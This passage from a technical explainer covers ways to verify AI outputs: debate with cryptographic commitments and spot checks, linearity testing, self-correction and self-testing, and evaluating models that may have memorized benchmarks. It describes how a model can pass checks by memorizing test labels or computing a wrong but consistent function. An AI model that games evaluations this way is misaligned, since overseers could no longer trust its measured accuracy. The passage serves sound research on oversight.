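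Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of debaters choosing the questions by using one AI system and a computation fixed in advance. They assume that the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers change. This fraction is a share of the questions that the computation itself asks, so there is no separate distribution μ to choose. One version works as follows:

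1. The AI system commits to a complete list of questions and answers, using a cryptographic fingerprint that prevents it from changing the list later.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation, run with these answers, produces the claimed output.
3. The user picks entries from the list at random and asks the judge those questions.

Suppose checking a contract takes 10,000 judgments and ε is 1%. The output is right if no more than 100 of the listed answers are wrong. If more are wrong, 300 random checks will miss all of them less than 5% of the time. The output can also be right when the judge makes some errors, as long as those errors and any false answers the checks miss total no more than 100.

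The method doesn't work for a computation whose result depends on every answer. For example, if one bad clause makes a whole contract unacceptable, changing one answer out of 10,000 can change the output. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rewording questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. But as with votes among language models, this helps only if the judges don't make the same errors.

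No published study appears to have measured ε for the questions that trained debaters put to human judges. *Cognitive Science*, part of AISI's research agenda, lists systematic human error as a research problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such errors are especially likely in AI alignment research, where many tasks lack clear success criteria and human judgment is systematically flawed. Breaking a task into smaller questions may not solve this, because some of them will also require difficult judgments on which experts disagree.

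## Testing whether a model is accurate enough to correct

The error rate that a classical corrector depends on is easier to measure than a debate judge's, because the user's own code generates the queries. If the user has a trusted way to compute f, they only have to decide how many random queries to check.

As with spot checks of a judge's answers, 300 error-free answers from a model show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. The test must require 1,375 error-free answers to reduce the chance of passing a model with a higher error rate to one in a million.

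Most correctors don't need a program with a perfect score. A program that is wrong on 0.5% of queries has about a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 queries, yet a two-query corrector could easily repair it. The user can instead estimate the error rate and allow for sampling error. If P makes 30 mistakes in 300 queries, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error rate below 17.1% with 95% confidence. This is under the 25% limit, and at that rate about 280 trials reduce the chance of a wrong vote to below one in a million.

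A benchmark score on natural data can't replace this measurement. The model that failed on every number above 500,000 was 95% accurate on natural inputs but only 50% accurate on the corrector's queries. The developer may also have trained the model on the benchmark, but can't have trained it on random numbers that the user hasn't drawn yet.

### The linearity test

Without trusted answers, the user can still check whether P's answers are consistent with each other. The linearity test checks whether P(x) + P(y) equals P(x + y) for a random pair x and y. Its *rejection rate* is the share of such pairs that fail, which the user can estimate by repeating the test.

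If P differs from some linear function on a share ε of inputs, the union bound limits the rejection rate to 3ε. The user needs the reverse, a bound on ε based on the rejection rate. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues explain in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* how this bound follows from the 1990 analysis. If the rejection rate is below 2/9, the share of inputs on which P differs from the nearest linear function is at most 3/2 times that rate. For example, a rejection rate of 3% means that P differs from that function on between 1% and 4.5% of inputs. If 300 random pairs all pass, P differs on less than 1.5% of inputs, with 95% confidence.

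The proof uses the corrector to define a function g. For each input u, g(u) is the most common value of P(u + v) − P(v) over all v, which is the answer the corrector would return after enough trials.

1. Compare two trials at u, with random v and w. They agree if P(u + v) + P(w) and P(u + w) + P(v) both equal P(u + v + w). Each of these is a linearity check on a random pair, so the trials disagree at most twice as often as the test rejects, which is less than 4/9 of the time.
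2. Two random votes can match more than 5/9 of the time only if one answer gets more than 2/3 of the votes. With a share of exactly 2/3, they would match at most 4/9 + 1/9 of the time.
3. For a random v, each of these equations therefore holds with probability above 2/3: g(x) = P(x + v) − P(v), g(y) = P(v) − P(v − y), and g(x + y) = P(x + v) − P(v − y). Some v must satisfy all three, and adding the first two then gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). So g is linear.
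4. Wherever P(u) differs from g(u), more than 2/3 of the checks that use u as their first number fail. The rejection rate is therefore at least 2/3 of the share of inputs on which P and g differ.

A rejection rate below 2/9 thus guarantees that, at every input, one answer is expected to get more than 2/3 of the corrector's votes, and that these winning answers form a linear function. The corrector then needs only 249 trials to find the winning answer at a given input with less than a one-in-a-million chance of error.

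The limit of 2/9 is exact. Bellare and colleagues give an example by Don Coppersmith. In its simplest form, it is a program that rounds a number modulo 99 to the nearest multiple of 3. The program fails the test only when x and y both leave a remainder of 1 or both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which happens for 2/9 of pairs. But it differs from every linear function on at least 2/3 of inputs. At an input of 4, two thirds of the corrector's votes are for 3 and one third are for 6, so 3 wins, but the winning answers across all inputs don't form a linear function.

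For functions from bit strings to a single bit, the bound is simpler: the share of inputs on which P differs from the nearest linear function is at most the rejection rate, however high that rate is. Raskhodnikova (2020), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, gives a short proof using Fourier coefficients. With bits written as 1 and −1, the chance that P passes is

½ + ½ × (the sum of the cubes of P's coefficients).

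Each coefficient equals 1 minus twice the share of inputs on which P differs from that parity. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so the sum of their cubes is at most the largest coefficient. P therefore passes with probability at most 1 minus its distance to the nearest parity. The majority of three entries has coefficients ½, ½, ½ and −½, whose cubes add up to ¼, so it fails 3/8 of the time. It differs from the nearest parity on 1/4 of inputs.

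These results measure distance under uniform inputs. Khot and Mittal (2025), in *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime*, study tests on input strings in which each bit is 1 with a fixed probability other than 1/2, and measure distance under that distribution. A user would need this kind of test for a corrector whose queries resemble natural data.

### Ruling out the wrong linear function

The linearity test uses P but not f, so a program that computes the wrong linear function passes every time. Suppose f multiplies by 7 modulo 101 and P multiplies by 8. P passes on every pair of inputs, although it is wrong on 100 of the 101 inputs. If the user then tries to correct P at 20, every trial returns 59 instead of 39.

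*A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof of Correctness* (2014) distinguishes *property testing*, which checks whether P is close to some function in a class, from self-testing, which checks whether P is close to a particular function f. A self-tester for a linear function therefore needs some known facts about f.

Warmbrand describes a *neighbor test* that supplies them. For multiplication by 7, it draws a random z and checks whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 7. The program that multiplies by 8 fails this test every time. Checking only that P(1) is 7 would be much weaker, because P could be right at 1 and wrong almost everywhere else. The user could also run the corrector at 1 and compare the result with 7, since a linear function modulo n is determined by its value at 1.

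When both factors are inputs, the neighbor test checks that P(z + 1, y) = P(z, y) + y, which takes only addition and no known products. The self-tester that Warmbrand gives for modular multiplication runs 1,152 ln(4/β) linearity checks and 32 ln(4/β) neighbor checks. It rejects P if more than 1/144 of the linearity checks or more than 1/4 of the neighbor checks fail. For 95% confidence, this takes about 15,400 queries.

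The tester reliably passes programs that are wrong on at most 1/864 of inputs and reliably fails those that are wrong on at least 1/16. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs may therefore fail even though the corrector could repair it. The user can avoid rejecting such programs by estimating the rejection rate more precisely, which takes more queries.

The linearity test alone is enough for ordinary multiplication of whole numbers. Suppose the inputs are below 100 and the corrector's sums wrap around, so that 60 + 70 becomes 30. The true products satisfy 7 × 60 + 7 × 70 = 7 × 30 + 700, where the 700 makes up for the wrap. A program that multiplies by 8 instead of 7 gives 1,040 on the left and 940 on the right. About half of random pairs wrap, so the test detects the error quickly.

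Other functions need many more known values. For example, a parity of 100 bits needs 100, and a user who has all 100 already knows the function.

### Evaluating a model that may have memorized the test

Talwar asks when a user can estimate a model's accuracy if the developer may have had access to the user's labeled examples. A model that scores 99% on a public benchmark, for example, may have memorized the answers. Talwar puts no restriction on how the developer trained the model.

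A user who sees only the model's answers on the benchmark can test whether the model is accurate enough only if a limited number of inputs account for nearly all of the natural distribution. Talwar proves this by comparing two models that answer every benchmark question correctly. One is also right on all other inputs and the other is wrong on all of them, but the user sees identical answers from both.

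Some natural distributions meet the condition. In one collection of Reddit posts, 10,000 words make up nearly 93% of all word occurrences, so a large enough benchmark can cover most of what a speech model must pronounce. A corrector's uniform queries don't meet the condition, because a stored list of one million random queries covers only 0.01% of a domain of ten billion. A model could be right on the whole list and wrong everywhere else, so the user must draw new queries each time they test a new model.

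New labels may be expensive, so Talwar also considers a user who has old labeled examples, new unlabeled inputs and permission to query the model on any input. This user cannot establish that P is accurate by checking that it agrees with the old labels and then using a property tester to confirm that it is close to some function in the right class. Talwar's counterexample is a P that is right on every labeled example but computes a different function from the same class everywhere else. It would pass both checks, but if the functions were parities and the inputs were uniform, it would be wrong on half of all inputs.

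A self-corrector exposes this program. Its queries almost never land on the memorized examples, so the corrected answer g(x) comes from the other function, even when x itself is a memorized example. About half of the corrected answers will then disagree with the labels. Talwar turns this into a general method:

1. Run the corrector on each labeled example, and find how often g(x) differs from the label.
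2. Draw new unlabeled inputs, and find how often P(x) differs from g(x).
3. Add the two rates and a margin of about α for sampling error. The result is an upper bound on P's error rate.

The theorem requires that each of the corrector's queries have the natural distribution, that the corrected function g belong to the same class as f, and that g's distance from P be at most a constant times that of the closest function in the class. The user then needs L labeled examples, where L is proportional to the class's VC dimension divided by α², ignoring logarithmic factors. If the corrector needs m samples for each input, the user also needs about Lm new unlabeled inputs, plus a number proportional to 1/α² for the second step. With high probability, the estimate is not too low, and it is too high by at most a constant times α plus P's distance from the class.

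The user needs more labels as the VC dimension grows because the developer may have seen the labels and chosen a wrong function that fits them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ parities of 100 bits, and on uniform inputs a wrong one has a one-half chance of matching each label. Ten labels would leave about 2⁹⁰ wrong parities that fit all of them. With 120 labels, the chance that any wrong parity fits is below one in a million. Talwar proves that the labels must be enough to determine f, no matter how many unlabeled inputs the user has. Otherwise, the developer could pick at random among the functions that fit, and the user couldn't tell whether the choice was right.

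Parities are also Talwar's main example for non-uniform data. The bits must be independent, and each must be 1 with a probability between 10% and 90%. Kopparty and Saraf's construction then provides a corrector with natural queries. For strings of d bits and a margin of α, the method takes roughly d/α² labeled examples and a similar number of unlabeled ones. With 100 bits and a margin of 5%, that is on the order of 40,000 of each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

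A second example covers functions that depend on only k of the d input bits, when no input is more than twice as likely as it would be under the uniform distribution. The number of labels needed grows with 2ᵏ but only logarithmically with d.

Talwar argues that evaluating P can be useful even when the user has enough labels to determine f, and so could learn f and discard P. Learning a parity from correct labels takes only linear algebra, but if a small share of the labels are wrong, it is believed to be computationally hard, while the evaluation remains efficient. The user may also want to measure several properties of a large model that many people share, and training a replacement for each purpose could cost too much.

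The guarantee holds only if f belongs to the assumed class and the data have the assumed distribution, and the evaluation doesn't check either assumption. This restricts the guarantee's use for language models. Talwar says that shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions, a common check for memorization, is somewhat like self-correction. But a shuffled question still depends on the original, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Talwar leaves open whether such an evaluation could work without a self-corrector.

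### Tests for approximate answers

Networks that return real numbers rarely satisfy P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y) exactly, so the tester has to allow a small difference. Kiwi and colleagues point out a problem with using the same tolerance for every input. A good program's rounding errors may grow with the input, and a tolerance large enough to allow them may also pass programs with serious errors on small inputs.

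The tests allow the tolerance to grow with the size of the input, though more slowly than the input, and the proofs use a median in place of the most common value. The guarantees are loose. If the error exceeds a constant tolerance in at most one check in 3,840, the program P is within 34 times that tolerance of some linear function on at least 98% of inputs. The test must also query numbers up to eight times as large as those the guarantee covers, because sums of whole numbers can fall outside that range instead of wrapping around.

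A tolerance proportional to the input is too loose for the ordinary linearity test. Consider a program that should multiply by 7 but returns 7x + 0.01x·log₂(|x| + 1). For every pair of inputs, the two sides of the check differ by at most 2% of the larger input. But the program multiplies by 7.01 when x is 1 and by about 7.2 when x is one million, and the multiplier grows without limit.

In *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error*, Magniez repairs the test by enlarging small inputs. For a guarantee that covers numbers up to n, the tester doubles x until its magnitude is at least n/2. After k doublings, it checks whether P(2ᵏx + y) is close to 2ᵏP(x) + P(y). This multiplies any error at a small x by 2ᵏ, making it easy to see. If the rejection rate is at most δ, and δ is below 1/512, then P differs from some linear function by at most 137 times the proportional tolerance on all but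 a fraction 32δ of inputs.

### When the corrector's trials disagree

The corrector's votes can also be used to detect errors during use, without labels or extra queries. Two trials of the linear corrector at the same x can disagree only if at least one of their four queries gets a wrong answer. If P's error rate is ε, the fraction of pairs of trials that disagree is therefore at most 4ε. So if 40% of pairs disagree at some input, P must be wrong on at least 10% of queries. Disagreement could reveal that a machine has developed a fault, or that a supplier has replaced the model with a less accurate one since the last test.

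Agreement among the votes is much weaker evidence. The votes were also unanimous or nearly unanimous for the program that multiplies by 8, the one-sided split and the program that remembered its previous query, and they were wrong in all three cases.

Agreement at one input also doesn't guarantee agreement at others. Suppose P multiplies by 7 modulo ten billion and is right for inputs below five billion, but adds 50 to the answer for all other inputs. At x = 20, the two queries nearly always fall in the same half of the domain, so the errors cancel and almost all the votes are for the right answer. At x = five billion, the queries always fall in opposite halves, so the votes split evenly between an answer that is 50 too high and one that is 50 too low. A user who had corrected only small inputs would not have noticed the problem, but the linearity test rejects this program on five eighths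 of random pairs.
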